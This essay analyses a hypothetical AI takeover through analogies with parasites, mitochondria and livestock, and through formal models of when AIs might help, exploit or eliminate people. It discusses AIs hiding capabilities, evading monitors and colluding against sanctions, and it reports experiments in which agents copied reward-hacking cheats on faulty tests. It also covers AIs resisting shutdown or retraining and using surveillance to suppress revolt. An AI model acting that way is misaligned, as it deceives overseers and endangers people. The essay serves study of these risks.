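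A microbe can also help by consuming its host's waste. One marine worm has no excretory system and houses bacteria that help with digestion. The more waste such bacteria eat, the more they can multiply and the better off the worm is. In cases like these, inheriting microbes from parents can even slow the evolution of benefits, because it leaves fewer uninfected hosts for a more helpful microbe to colonise.

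Many mutualisms probably didn't begin as parasitism. *Zoothamnium niveum*, a colony of single-celled organisms that grows on sunken wood, is covered in bacteria that need both sulphide from the rotting wood and oxygen from the surrounding water. The colony exposes them to both by repeatedly contracting towards the wood and stretching out again. *The giant ciliate Zoothamnium niveum and its thiotrophic epibiont Candidatus Thiobios zoothamnicoli* (Bright, Espada-Hinojosa and colleagues, 2014) interprets the relationship as one in which the partners benefit from each other's by-products. Most of the bacterium's close relatives live without a host, so its ancestors may never have been parasites.

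People could also benefit from by-products of what an AI does for itself. If an AI needed a reliable electricity grid, it might supply power to every town along the lines, even if it didn't care about anyone who lived there. But this benefit would last only as long as supplying the towns took almost none of the AI's resources.

A relationship can also be partly parasitic and partly mutualistic. Girard and colleagues studied a parasite of the Asian tiger mosquito that harms mosquitoes when food is scarce. Infected mothers laid about as many eggs as uninfected ones, but their larvae were 8.4% larger. The parasite infected 89% of the larvae that grew up in the water where their infected mothers had laid eggs, compared with 12% of those that hatched in clean water. The parasite can therefore benefit from the mother's reproduction and still reach unrelated mosquitoes.

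Girard and colleagues note that there are few direct observations of inheritance turning a parasite into a mutualist. There is better evidence that inheritance can make a parasite milder.

### Mitochondria and livestock

Mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in animal cells, descend from bacteria that began living inside another microbe more than a billion years ago. Most of their ancestors' genes have since disappeared or moved to the cell's nucleus. Human mitochondria have only 37 genes left and cannot live outside a cell. The partnership has lasted, but it is very unequal, since the nucleus now controls most of what mitochondria do.

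Cells can lose mitochondria that they no longer need. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in animals' guts, has none, although its ancestors did. It gets energy by other means, but its ancestors still needed mitochondria to help make the clusters of iron and sulphur that many proteins require. Genes acquired from bacteria seem to have let the cell make these clusters outside the mitochondria, which eventually disappeared even though they had been essential for a very long time.

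Domesticated species are another example of unequal partners. Chickens vastly outnumber the wild jungle fowl they descend from, but most chickens raised for meat live for only a few weeks. Domestic silk moths can no longer fly. Many domesticated species have reproduced extremely successfully because of people, but this is little evidence of how well the animals live. Their numbers also depend on what people want, as the decline of horses showed.

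People today are more like the farmers than the livestock, because they choose which AI models to copy and which to retire. After a takeover, the AI would make those choices, and people could be more like mitochondria.

An AI that depended on people would also have a reason to replace them, because a partner it can't do without is a weakness. Aphids depend on a bacterium called *Buchnera* for nutrients, so they suffer when heat damages the bacterium's proteins, according to Gerardo and Hurst. Aphids can't plan to replace *Buchnera*, but the AI would see the danger of a strike or an epidemic and could start building robots.

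### Humans and AI as one organism

The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested in 2025 that people and AI might one day evolve into a single organism, as the ancestors of mitochondria and their hosts did. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's summary, *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), people would provide reproduction and energy, and AI would handle information. Hochberg calls such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because earlier mergers also involved a loss of autonomy but produced more complex and stable forms of life.

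Natural selection could act on people and AI together only if children inherited the combination. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) proposes copying the algorithms on parents' AI devices to their children's devices, which would be vertical transmission of AI. An AI would then leave more copies of itself if it helped its family raise more children, and might leave none if it drove the family to despair.

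The idea also applies to organisations. Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) describes a hypothetical business whose routines and knowledge are stored in an AI. Copies of the AI could then start new businesses with new staff, and competition would favour the combinations of AI and staff that produced the most successful copies. These businesses would probably select and train people to follow the AI's routines.

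Rainey argues that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the partner that started the merger will end up in charge. People might become "essential but subordinate", like mitochondria, even though they created the AI.

This kind of selection would be very slow in families. Suppose an inherited AI helped a family have 10% more children in each generation than other families. Such families would take about seven generations, or roughly 200 years, to double their numbers relative to the rest. But companies replace AI models in months. If a company sent every family the same update, its AI would spread horizontally, and the update could erase whatever the families' own AIs had learned.

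Even without such updates, inheritance would favor AI that increases the number of children people have, whether or not it makes anyone happy. The cells in a successful organism aren't necessarily well off either. A body constantly replaces its skin cells, and a successful AI-run business might treat its workers similarly.

### How competition could favour helpful AI

Selection among AIs could happen much faster than selection among families. In November 2026, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT published *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, which models when selection among AIs might favour those that help people.

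An AI lineage in the model consists of many copies, which can all fail together because of what they share. OpenAI, for example, ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. In each generation of AI, a copy can either spend a fraction *c* of its resources on helping people and the rest on multiplying, or spend everything on multiplying. The whole lineage also fails with probability *p*. People then restore some of its copies, and are more likely to choose the helpful ones. Helping therefore slows a lineage's growth in normal times but saves part of it when the lineage fails.

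Suppose helping uses a tenth of a copy's resources, a failure happens once every 50 generations, and people then restore every helpful copy and no others. The table shows the size of different lineages after 49 normal generations and one failure, relative to a lineage that never helped and never failed.

| Share of copies that help | Relative size before the failure | Fraction restored | Relative size afterwards |
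|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 20% | 0.37 | 0.2 | 0.074 |
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.041 |
| 100% | 0.006 | 1 | 0.006 |

The lineage that never helps grows fastest until the failure wipes it out, while the one that always helps survives intact but has grown very little. In the long run, selection favours lineages in which about 20% of copies help, and this doesn't require any of the AIs to plan or care about people.

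More generally, if people help AIs only after failures, the share of helpful copies that selection favours is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*a*/(2*s* − 1)

with results below 0 counting as 0 and those above 1 as 1. Here *s* is people's accuracy, which has to be above one half. It is the chance that they restore a helpful copy, while the chance that they restore a selfish one is 1 − *s*. The lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of people's ability to restore it, is *a*. The first term measures how useful the insurance is. The second reduces it because people mistakenly rescue some selfish copies, and the third because the AI can rescue itself.

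With *p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.1, as in the example, the formula gives these thresholds.

| People's accuracy | Share that helps if AI can't restore itself | Self-restoration (*a*) at which help disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 95% | 15% | 13% |
| 90% | 8% | 6% |
| 85% | 0% | Help never evolves |

Selection favours help only if accuracy is above about 86%, even when the AI depends completely on people. Once the AI can restore itself a fifth as well as people can, even perfect accuracy is not enough. These conditions would be easier to meet if failures were more common or helping took fewer resources. Lo and Zhao present the thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody has good estimates of the quantities involved.

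Rewarding helpful AIs in normal times would work better than relying on failures. If the extra reward for helping at least makes up for what a copy loses by helping, selection favours lineages in which every copy helps. At 95% accuracy, the reward would have to be worth at least 11% of what a copy normally has for multiplying.

The insurance also works less well if copies don't act independently. If every copy in a lineage behaves the same way at any given time, the lineage can't protect itself by having a few helpful members. With the same numbers and an AI that can't restore itself, always helping then beats never helping in the model only if people are more than about 99.4% accurate. Copies of one AI model may well behave alike, so the 86% threshold is probably too low.

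### How the advantage disappears

An AI could build its own backups and repair systems. In Lo and Zhao's model, a lineage can use the same resources either to help people or to improve its ability to restore itself. It switches entirely to self-repair once that protects it more than helping people would. AIs might therefore help people for decades and then stop within a few generations of models, even though people had done nothing differently.

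The same thing could happen without better technology. If people can restore only a certain number of copies, each copy gets less help as the AI population grows. Suppose a lineage can restore itself 2% as well as people can. If ten times as many AIs then share the same human help, this figure rises to 20%, which is about where helpfulness disappears even with perfect accuracy. If the AI population can keep growing without people, helpfulness will not return. Otherwise, a failure may shrink the population enough to make people's help worthwhile again.

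People might also stop checking which AIs are helpful. Checking takes effort, but even people who don't check can benefit from better-behaved AI. The model treats checkers and non-checkers as two hereditary types. If both types benefit equally from helpful AI, the checkers leave fewer descendants and eventually disappear. If checkers get some extra benefit, checking can spread, but only once enough people do it to change how AIs behave.

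This part of the model is the least realistic. People can learn to check an AI even if their parents didn't, and a government could use taxes to pay inspectors. But the inspectors would have to tell helpful AIs from those that only seemed helpful, and voters might stop funding the inspectors after a long period without trouble.

### Survival without growth

Selection might favour some help but not enough to keep the human population growing. In the model, helpful AI activity increases human population growth and selfish activity reduces it. Both effects become stronger as AI becomes more common relative to people. If each unit of helpful activity does twice as much good as a unit of selfish activity does harm, and AI becomes so common that its effects swamp all other influences on population growth, at least a third of AI activity has to be helpful for the human population to grow. In the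 earlier example, selection favoured a share of no more than 20%, so the human population would shrink even though AIs were still helping people.

Lo and Zhao prove that an AI that can't recover from failures without human help won't drive the human population to zero. As the number of people falls, they can restore fewer AIs, so each failure shrinks the AI population more, and the remaining AIs do less harm. In one simulation, the AI population collapsed, the human population recovered, and then both began to grow again.

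This is weak protection, because the proof allows the human population to fall extremely low before recovering. It also assumes the population can shrink indefinitely without reaching zero, but a real population of a few thousand could die out in one bad winter.

If the AI can restore itself well enough to grow without people, people may either die out or reach lasting growth. More people can provide more help, which makes it more worthwhile for AIs to be helpful, which lets the population grow further. The same process can run in reverse. In 1,000 simulations that differed only in when AI failures happened, people reached the point of lasting growth within ten human generations in 52%. In one run where people died out, AI failed only once in the first human generation, so it became common before people could offer it much. In one where they reached lasting growth, AI failed five times in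 that generation.

### When people's flourishing would benefit an AI

Lo and Zhao's mechanism works only if people are free to decide which AIs to restore. After a takeover, there might be no competing lineages to choose between, and an AI in power could force people to repair it. The mechanism is therefore more relevant to preventing exploitation than to ending it.

A single AI in control would at least avoid the free-rider problem. If it spent resources to make people healthier and better educated, no rival could take the benefits. This is the position of Olson's stationary bandit, who gains when his subjects prosper. But this arrangement leads to mutualism only if people can supply the AI with something worth more to it than their upkeep, as in Mohseni's exchange condition, and if they supply more of it when they are better off than they were before AI.

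How much the AI spends on people also depends on what else it could do with the resources. Suppose that a person who receives *x* units of resources produces 2*k*√*x* units of output, and that one unit of resources is enough for the pre-AI standard of living. The AI can get *R* units of output by using a unit of resources elsewhere. It gets the most output by spending on each person until one more unit would produce only *R*, which happens when *x* = (*k*/*R*)². If *k* is 1.2 and *R* is 1, each person gets 1.44 units and lives better than before AI. If better robots then raise *R* to 2, each person gets only 0.36 units, even though *k* has not changed.

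For exploitation to turn into mutual benefit, whatever makes people productive would also have to make their lives good. An AI might pay for surgery that gets a miner back to work but not for her retirement, or for a school that teaches wiring but not one that teaches history. Treating people well would also have to get more work from them than threatening them does. This is most plausible for work that needs initiative and is hard to supervise, such as research. But AI is already taking over much of that work, and the manual jobs it still needs people for are often easier to supervise.

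## Would an exploitative arrangement last?

Exploitation could end even if it never became mutually beneficial. Rival AIs could take more from people than people can survive losing. A single AI could become strong enough to abandon the terms it had accepted when it was weaker. People could also rebel.

### Several parasites in one host

A parasite that harms its host less spreads for longer, because the host lives longer. It gets all of that benefit if it has the host to itself, but only part of it if other strains are there too.

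In the earlier square-root example, a strain alone in its host did best at a virulence of 0.1 per day. Suppose instead that every host carries two unrelated strains, and that the host's extra death rate is the sum of their virulences. When one strain kills the host, the other's infection ends too, so each strain does best at a virulence of 0.1 per day plus the other's virulence.

| Virulence of strain A | Virulence of strain B | New infections by A | New infections by B |
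|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The strains would do best together at 0.05 each, but either can gain by becoming harsher. In this example the escalation never stops, and by the last row neither strain replaces itself. Real parasites would reach some limit, but most models still predict that competition between unrelated strains raises virulence. Cressler and colleagues describe experiments on malaria in rodents in which the most harmful strain dominated mixed infections.

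Competition between strains in the same host does not always make an infection more harmful. A strain can gain by exploiting the host less if the other strains are close relatives, because the relatives that benefit carry many of the same genes. Some bacteria make toxins that kill rival strains, and hosts with a mixture of these bacteria tend to survive better than hosts with only one strain. Other bacteria release molecules that collect iron from the host, and neighbouring bacteria can use these molecules too. Strains that do not make the molecules can rely on strains that do, so mixed infections are milder.

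All three exceptions could have counterparts among AIs. Copies of an AI that shared a goal might agree not to overwork people. Rivals that fought each other would have fewer resources for controlling people, although people could die in the fighting. And if exploitation required a shared surveillance system, each AI might leave the others to maintain it.

### Competition without more deaths

In *Influence of Multiple Infection and Relatedness on Virulence* (2014), Buono, López-Villavicencio and colleagues studied a parasitic fungus that castrates white campion (*Silene latifolia*), a short-lived wildflower. The fungus destroys the flowers' ovaries and replaces their pollen with spores, which pollinators carry to other plants. In 2008, the researchers planted 1,021 seedlings in a garden in France and put the fungus on about 95% of them. They checked the plants every July until all had died,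 and used genetic markers to identify the strain on each diseased branch.

Plants with several strains had more of their branches castrated than plants with one. They were also less likely to recover, though this difference was clear only after the first winter. But they didn't die any sooner. Plants that caught the disease lived almost five months longer, on average, than plants that never did. This may be partly because a plant that lives longer has more summers in which to catch the disease, but that can't explain why diseased plants were also generally less likely to die in the following year.

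The link between infection by several strains and castration is less certain than it looks. The researchers recognised a multiple infection only when they found different strains on different branches, so they could not detect one in a plant with a single diseased branch. The experiment also compared plants within a single generation, so it doesn't show the fungus evolving to be harsher. The strains that shared a plant were about as closely related as siblings, apparently because unrelated strains keep each other out, so the experiment provides little evidence about competition between unrelated strains.

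Still, the plants suggest that competition between parasites needn't shorten the host's life. Rival AIs might likewise compete first for what people can live without, so exploitation could get much worse while the death rate stayed the same.

If the rivals shared their workers, they might not even keep them alive. Suppose ten AIs use a power grid that human crews maintain, and each unit of resources spent on the crews yields electricity worth five units, which the AIs divide equally. An AI with the grid to itself would get back five units for each one it spent, but each of the ten gets back only half a unit, so it does better to leave the spending to the others. If they all do this, the crews starve, although every AI would have been better off if they had all fed them.

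### How ruthless AIs could spread

Mohseni models how selection could remove AIs that leave people anything. Variants of an AI multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves people a share *x_a* and keeps 1 − *x_a*. A misaligned variant leaves them nothing, but monitors catch it with probability *q* and take away a fraction σ of its resources. On average it keeps 1 − σ*q*, so misaligned variants spread if

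σ*q* < *x_a*

Suppose that aligned variants leave a tenth of their resources for people, and that monitors catch 40% of misaligned variants and take half of what they have. The expected sanction, σ*q*, is 0.2. Misaligned variants keep 80% of their resources on average while aligned ones keep 90%, so the misaligned ones die out. If monitors caught only 10% of the misaligned variants, those variants would keep 95% on average and displace the aligned ones.

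The monitors might be AIs from the same population. If misaligned AIs never report each other, detection becomes less likely as they spread. With a fraction *z* of the population misaligned, the expected sanction falls to (1 − *z*) times its initial value, σ*q*₀. This creates a tipping point at

*z*† = 1 − *x_a* / (σ*q*₀)

If *x_a* = 0.1 and the initial expected sanction is 0.2, the tipping point comes when half the AIs are misaligned. At 40%, the expected sanction is 0.12, which is more than the 0.1 that misaligned AIs save, so their numbers fall. At 60%, the expected sanction is 0.08, and misaligned AIs spread until no aligned AIs remain.

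The more aligned AIs leave for people, the easier those AIs are to displace. If aligned variants left people 15% instead of 10%, the tipping point would fall to a quarter of the population, and if they left 2%, it would rise to 90%. Selection would therefore work much less strongly against AIs that kept people alive on very little than against AIs that let them live well.

Mohseni counts any loss that a misaligned variant suffers as a sanction, including when developers retire it or customers leave it. After a takeover, people could no longer do either, so other AIs would have to impose the sanctions. One very generous AI couldn't make up for the rest. In another of Mohseni's results, AIs that care about people leave the giving to whichever AI cares most. The givers' share of resources shrinks, and if even one AI cares too little, people eventually fall to or below their pre-AI standard of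 living.

In the model, AIs give because they care, but the same arithmetic applies to an AI that feeds workers its rivals also use. It doesn't apply to an AI whose workers serve only that AI, because it would lose their labour if it stopped feeding them.

### Spread by imitation

Bad behaviour can spread among AIs even if none of them multiplies. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which AI agents worked on programming problems. Each problem had one faulty test that correct code always failed. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break its instructions and cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

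In the first experiment, 7% of agents that worked alone cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of each other's work, and 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

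Catching the cheats didn't stop them from spreading. In one experiment, a reviewer running on the same model as the workers rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated. In Mohseni's terms, detection was almost perfect but the sanction was close to zero, because the agent that cheated faced no penalty beyond rejection. Warnings from honest agents worked better, but only if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents still copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% when the cheat was marked as accepted.

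The cheating spread by imitation rather than selection, because the models' weights never changed and agents that cheated didn't get more copies of themselves. Selection needs rounds of growth and decline before a trait becomes common, whereas most of a team can copy a cheat in one round. Imitation can also fade more quickly. When a fresh agent took over with only notes from an agent that had seen an accepted cheat, it cheated on a new problem 39% of the time, hardly more than the 32% without such exposure. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

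Cheating on a faulty test is also very different from letting people starve, and models differ. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. But the experiments suggest a danger that Mohseni's model leaves out, which is that imitation could quickly push a population of AIs past the tipping point and selection could then keep it there.

### Promises from a growing power

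An AI that still needed people might promise to keep feeding them once robots could do all the work. People would have little reason to believe the promise, because by then the AI would gain by breaking it.

Political scientists have studied this problem as a cause of war. Fighting destroys things, so some peaceful division should leave both sides better off. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states might fight anyway. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which a state may be unable to bind itself to a deal it will later want to break. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that a large and rapid shift in power can lead to war in this way even if each side knows exactly how strong the other is.

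Suppose people and an AI could fight a war over everything they have, and the war would destroy a fifth of it. The AI has a 30% chance of winning now and will have an 80% chance once it has built more robots. If people fight now, they can expect 70% of the remaining four-fifths, or 0.56 of the original total. If they wait, the AI could expect 0.64 from a war and won't settle for less, which leaves people with at most 0.36. If they care enough about the future, they should fight now.

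Both sides would prefer a permanent split that gave people 60% and the AI 40%, since the AI can expect only 0.24 from fighting now. But the AI would abandon that split as soon as it could get 0.64 by force. In general, if war destroys a fraction *d* and the AI's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ, patient people do better to fight when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

Here the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2. If the AI's chance were going to rise only to 50%, the left side would be 0.16, and people would do better to wait. If the shift took centuries, only people who cared a great deal about their distant descendants would have a reason to fight now, so a slow loss of power may provoke less resistance than a sudden one.

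In Mohseni's version, people can halt AI development instead of going to war. They do so if they expect the next agreement to leave them worse off than the present one. The halt is wasteful if some other agreement would have been better for both sides. In one example, the AI was about to become 50 times as capable. If it didn't care about people, they halted development wastefully in 65% of the situations Mohseni tried. This rose to 86% when its care was 0.8 on the scale from 0 to 1, because the AI was already giving people more, so they had more to lose. Wasteful halts had disappeared by a care level of 0.998.

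To act in time, people would also have to know how capable the AI was. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, all capable AIs, including aligned ones, may gain by hiding their abilities. An AI hiding its abilities would then not be evidence that it had bad intentions.

After a takeover, people could no longer stop the AI, but their strikes and sabotage would do the most damage while it still needed them. Workers who expected robots to replace them in ten years would have a better chance of winning concessions right away than nine years later. The AI could work this out too, so it would have a reason to hide its progress on robots.

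A promise the AI could not break would solve the problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that AI agents could serve as commitment devices, because they could carry out agreements with complicated conditions. It warns that the same ability could enable extortion. An AI that could bind itself to feed people could also bind itself to cut off any district that went on strike, however much it needed that district's work. Mohseni adds that a commitment device must bind an AI that may later outthink whoever enforces the commitment. People would get the best terms if they built such a device while they still had leverage.

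### Legal rights for AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. Under present law, an AI is the property of the company that made it. If its goals differ from the company's, the company will want to switch it off or retrain it. The AI therefore has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to stop it before it can. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

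A right not to be switched off wouldn't solve this, in their view, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AIs improved, and it would benefit AIs only at people's expense. A contract not to destroy each other wouldn't work either, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue the other for breaking it.

Salib and Goldstein rely instead on billions of small trades, such as computing power in exchange for a cure for a disease. Courts could enforce each trade, and the expected gains from future trades could make peace worth more than victory. The threat of a fine could also deter AIs that owned property.

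Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs legal rights is meant for AIs of moderate power, which could do people great harm but would risk a lot in a war. It excludes AIs that could reliably overpower humanity, since these might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage could keep people valuable to AIs for longer than many expect. Mohseni replies that the gains from trade still shrink to nothing as AI becomes self-sufficient, and that legal rights prevent conflict only while an AI would lose more than it would gain by breaking the law.

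Legal rights might therefore help to prevent or delay a takeover, but they would offer much less protection after one, because the AI would control the courts. For example, the AI might let farmers own their land because ownership made them work harder, then take the land back once robots could farm it.

### Resistance

Parasites and hosts often end up in an arms race. Australia's rabbits evolved resistance to myxoma virus, and the virus evolved to suppress their immune systems. Such a race can continue indefinitely because each side keeps producing variants that are new to the other.

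The white campion plants also resisted the fungus. Of those with symptoms in 2008, 64% had none the following year, but recovery became rarer after that, perhaps because the fungus was better established by then. Buono and colleagues suggest that plants with several strains recovered less often because a defence that works against one strain may fail against another. People could have the same difficulty with several AIs if a method of sabotage that worked on one AI's robots failed on another's.

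Unlike rabbits, people wouldn't have to wait for evolution. They could invent a new way to disable robots and teach it to others within weeks. But an AI could adapt just as quickly, and it could also stop new forms of resistance from appearing, which no parasite can do. It could listen to every conversation, arrest organisers before a revolt began and decide what children learned. If it also decided who had children, it could select for obedience, as farmers have done with livestock. The arms race would then be over, and people's loss of power would be permanent.

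Mohseni represents resistance by γ, the fraction of the AI's maximum output that people could destroy if bargaining failed. If the AI neither needed people nor cared about them, this would be their only leverage. They could keep their pre-AI standard of living only if γ was greater than *x_h*, the share of resources needed to maintain it. In the earlier example, *x_h* was a quarter, so people who could destroy 30 of the AI's 100 units would have enough leverage. If the AI's output then grew to 10,000 units while people could still destroy only 30, γ would fall from 0.3 to 0.003. This leverage is also dangerous, because the AI would be better off without the people who threatened it.

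According to Powell, a state may also go to war because maintaining its defences forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. Similarly, an AI that spent three units a year on guards and repairs, with a discount rate of 5%, would be willing to give up as much as 60 units to eliminate the need for them. It could do so by killing everyone, or by building a surveillance system so thorough that nobody could organise a revolt.

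Good surveillance could therefore save people's lives by leaving them no chance of freeing themselves. In the earlier example, people produced 10 units a year for the AI and cost it 4, so at a discount rate of 8% they were worth 6/0.08 = 75 to it. The AI would kill them, because that would bring a one-time gain of 100. If surveillance reduced their yearly cost to 1, they would be worth about 112, and the AI would keep them. Killing them would also gain it less, because they would no longer be a threat.

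### One AI or many

A single AI in secure control would be like Olson's stationary bandit, and could keep exploiting people for as long as they were useful. But once robots had replaced people, the AI would neglect or eliminate them unless it cared about them. Exploitation would be permanent only if people could always do some work more cheaply than machines. Exploitation under a single AI therefore looks temporary, and seems more likely to end because machines replace people than because people revolt.

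With several AIs, the outcome depends mostly on who can use which workers.

| Who exploits people | While people are useful | Once machines replace them |
|---|---|---|
| One secure AI | Stable exploitation, possibly mutualism | Neglect or elimination, unless the AI cares |
| One AI that fears revolt | Tighter control, or early elimination | Elimination more likely than neglect |
| Several AIs that share the same workers | Growing exploitation, towards elimination | Neglect or elimination |
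| Several AIs, each with workers who can't leave | Exploitation, as under one AI | Neglect or elimination, with care at a disadvantage |
| Several AIs, with workers who can leave | Better terms, possibly mutualism | Neglect or elimination, with care at a disadvantage |

Competition helps people only if they can take their labour elsewhere. The AIs would have a reason to prevent this, for example by agreeing not to hire each other's workers, but each would be tempted to break the agreement when it was short of, say, electricians. People might also play rival AIs off against each other, which they couldn't do under a single ruler.

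Any of these arrangements could end. One AI might defeat the others, which would give it more reason to look after any workers who survived the war. A single AI might also become many. If it sent copies to run distant mines and cities, and some of them changed, the variants that used the fewest resources on people could grow fastest. To prevent this, the AI would have to monitor its copies. If the copies monitored one another, Mohseni's tipping point would apply to them too.

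## How bad would survival without power be?

Whether a lasting arrangement would be good news depends on how people lived under it. We can't judge that from the theory of virulence, which measures harm by lost survival or reproduction. Suppose an AI gives one group of people plenty of food, excellent medicine and a hundred years of life, but makes them sterile. A second group works in mines in constant pain, but each couple raises four children, where couples used to raise two. The AI has reduced the first group's fitness to zero and doubled the second's. The narrower measure, the extra death rate, would rate the first group as unharmed, like the tapeworm's long-lived ants. But it would also miss the miners' pain.

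Ethics needs other measures. One could ask how well people's lives go for them, how free they are, or what humanity can still achieve. These measures often disagree about the following cases:

- **Forced labour:** People mine copper to a quota and go hungry if they miss it.
- **Comfortable keeping:** People live in pleasant towns with good medicine and no work they dislike, but have no say in how the AI runs the world.
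- **Engineered contentment:** People work in the same mines for the same hours, but the AI has changed what they want, so they love it.

### Pleasure and satisfied desires

According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Hedonists would condemn forced labour and approve of the other two cases. The best-known objection comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined an "experience machine" that simulates any experience you want. Most people think that plugging into it wouldn't be good for them, however pleasant it was.

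According to desire theories, people are instead well off when they get what they want. This can explain what is wrong with the experience machine, since someone who wants real friends and gets simulated ones hasn't got what they wanted. But desire theories also seem to imply that engineered contentment is good for the miners, because they want to mine and they get to do it.

*The Desire Machine* illustrates this problem with an imaginary brain operation that makes you want everything that happens. You never feel frustrated again, but you also lose any reason to change anything and become lethargic. Desire theories seem to imply that you should have the operation, which most people would find hard to accept.

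One reply is to judge a change in desires by the desires you had before it. The miners wanted to leave the mines, so the AI harmed them by making them want to stay. But by this test, a child who wants to be an astronaut would be making a mistake by losing interest as they grow up. Judging the change by the new desires has a different problem, because it favours whichever desires are easiest to satisfy, such as wanting to take up woodworking rather than go to Mars. The easiest of all are those that the world already satisfies.

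Another reply allows only changes that make your desires more coherent, which rules out a sudden operation that replaces most of them. An AI could still meet this condition by changing people's desires slowly. One proposed rule of coherence is that you shouldn't want what you know is impossible. After a takeover, people would know that they could never govern themselves again, so under this rule their desires would become more coherent if they stopped wanting to.

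*The Desire Machine* instead proposes that desires can be more or less fitting, much as beliefs can be true or false. A desire is fitting to the extent that its object is worth wanting, and satisfying a more fitting desire adds more to your wellbeing. Suppose a miner has ten desires before the AI changes her. Two are satisfied, each with a fittingness of 0.9, so her wellbeing is 1.8. Afterwards all ten are satisfied, but each has a fittingness of only 0.1, so her wellbeing falls to 1.

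This gives the answer most people want, but only for some numbers. If the AI gave the miner 50 trivial desires instead of ten, her wellbeing would be 5. The theory could rule this out by giving the least fitting desires no weight. But it would then need a standard for which desires those are, so the miner would no longer be the only judge of how well her life was going.

### Learning to want less

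People can lose desires without anyone operating on them. The social theorist Jon Elster compared this to Aesop's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. The economist Amartya Sen concluded that happiness is a poor measure of wellbeing, because someone hungry, ill and homeless may have learned to "take pleasure in small mercies".

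Elster describes a psychological process without specifying what is good for people. The philosopher Serene Khader thinks a definition has to specify that. For her, a preference is adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, if it formed in conditions that were bad for their flourishing, and if we think they wouldn't have formed it in better ones. If children born in the mines grow up with no wish to read, their preference probably meets all three criteria. The case is less clear if people kept in comfort prefer a life without politics, because plenty of free people prefer that too.

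LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, reviews the evidence that this happens. Tania Burchardt studied British people born in 1970 and found that, among 16-year-olds who could stay in education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to. But the development scholar David Clark found only limited support for the claim that adaptation is widespread. Khader warns that outsiders may mistake a lack of options for adapted preferences, or fail to see that someone has made a reasonable trade-off. For example, someone might welcome AI rule because it had ended a war in her country, without having adapted her preferences to the loss of power.

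Even a real adaptive preference might be good for the person who has it. In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, Terlazzo (2018) argues that the same preference can be bad for someone from the standpoint of one time in her life and unobjectionable from another. If a woman hated the mines at 30 and loves them at 40, there may be no single answer to whether the change was good for her. But this argument does little to explain what is wrong with shaping people from birth, since they never had an earlier standpoint from which to object.

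Enoch, another philosopher, looks instead at what caused a person's preferences. He argues that preferences shaped by injustice are less autonomous, and that this affects how much satisfying them adds to the person's wellbeing. On this view, it matters that an AI made the miners content so that they would keep working.

A desire isn't suspect just because someone shaped it on purpose, though. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that public health campaigns deliberately try to make people want to smoke less, and that many institutions treat this as legitimate. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) suggests a better test, which asks whether people have real options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, can change their minds about what they want, and have a say in the systems that shape their choices. A smoker can ignore a health warning or take up smoking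 again later, but the contented miners can't resist the shaping of their desires or reverse it.

By this test, satisfaction that an AI produced by manipulation counts for less than satisfaction people reached themselves, but it may still count for something. If people had to spend their lives in the mines anyway, many would probably choose to enjoy it.

### Sparrow's argument about freedom

In 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would be a disaster even if the owner were kind. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

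1. People ought to want freedom.
2. If they ought to want freedom, they ought to want nothing to dominate them.
3. If they ought to want nothing to dominate them, they ought to want there to be no superintelligent AI, even a friendly one.
4. So they ought to want there to be no such AI.

The first premise needs little defence, since most people value freedom. The second relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's theory that freedom is the absence of domination. In his view, someone dominates you to the extent that they can interfere arbitrarily, meaning without your control, in choices you are in a position to make. A horse whose rider leaves the reins loose goes where it likes, but it isn't free, because the rider can pull the reins at any moment. Democratic laws interfere with people, but they needn't dominate anyone, because citizens can challenge them.

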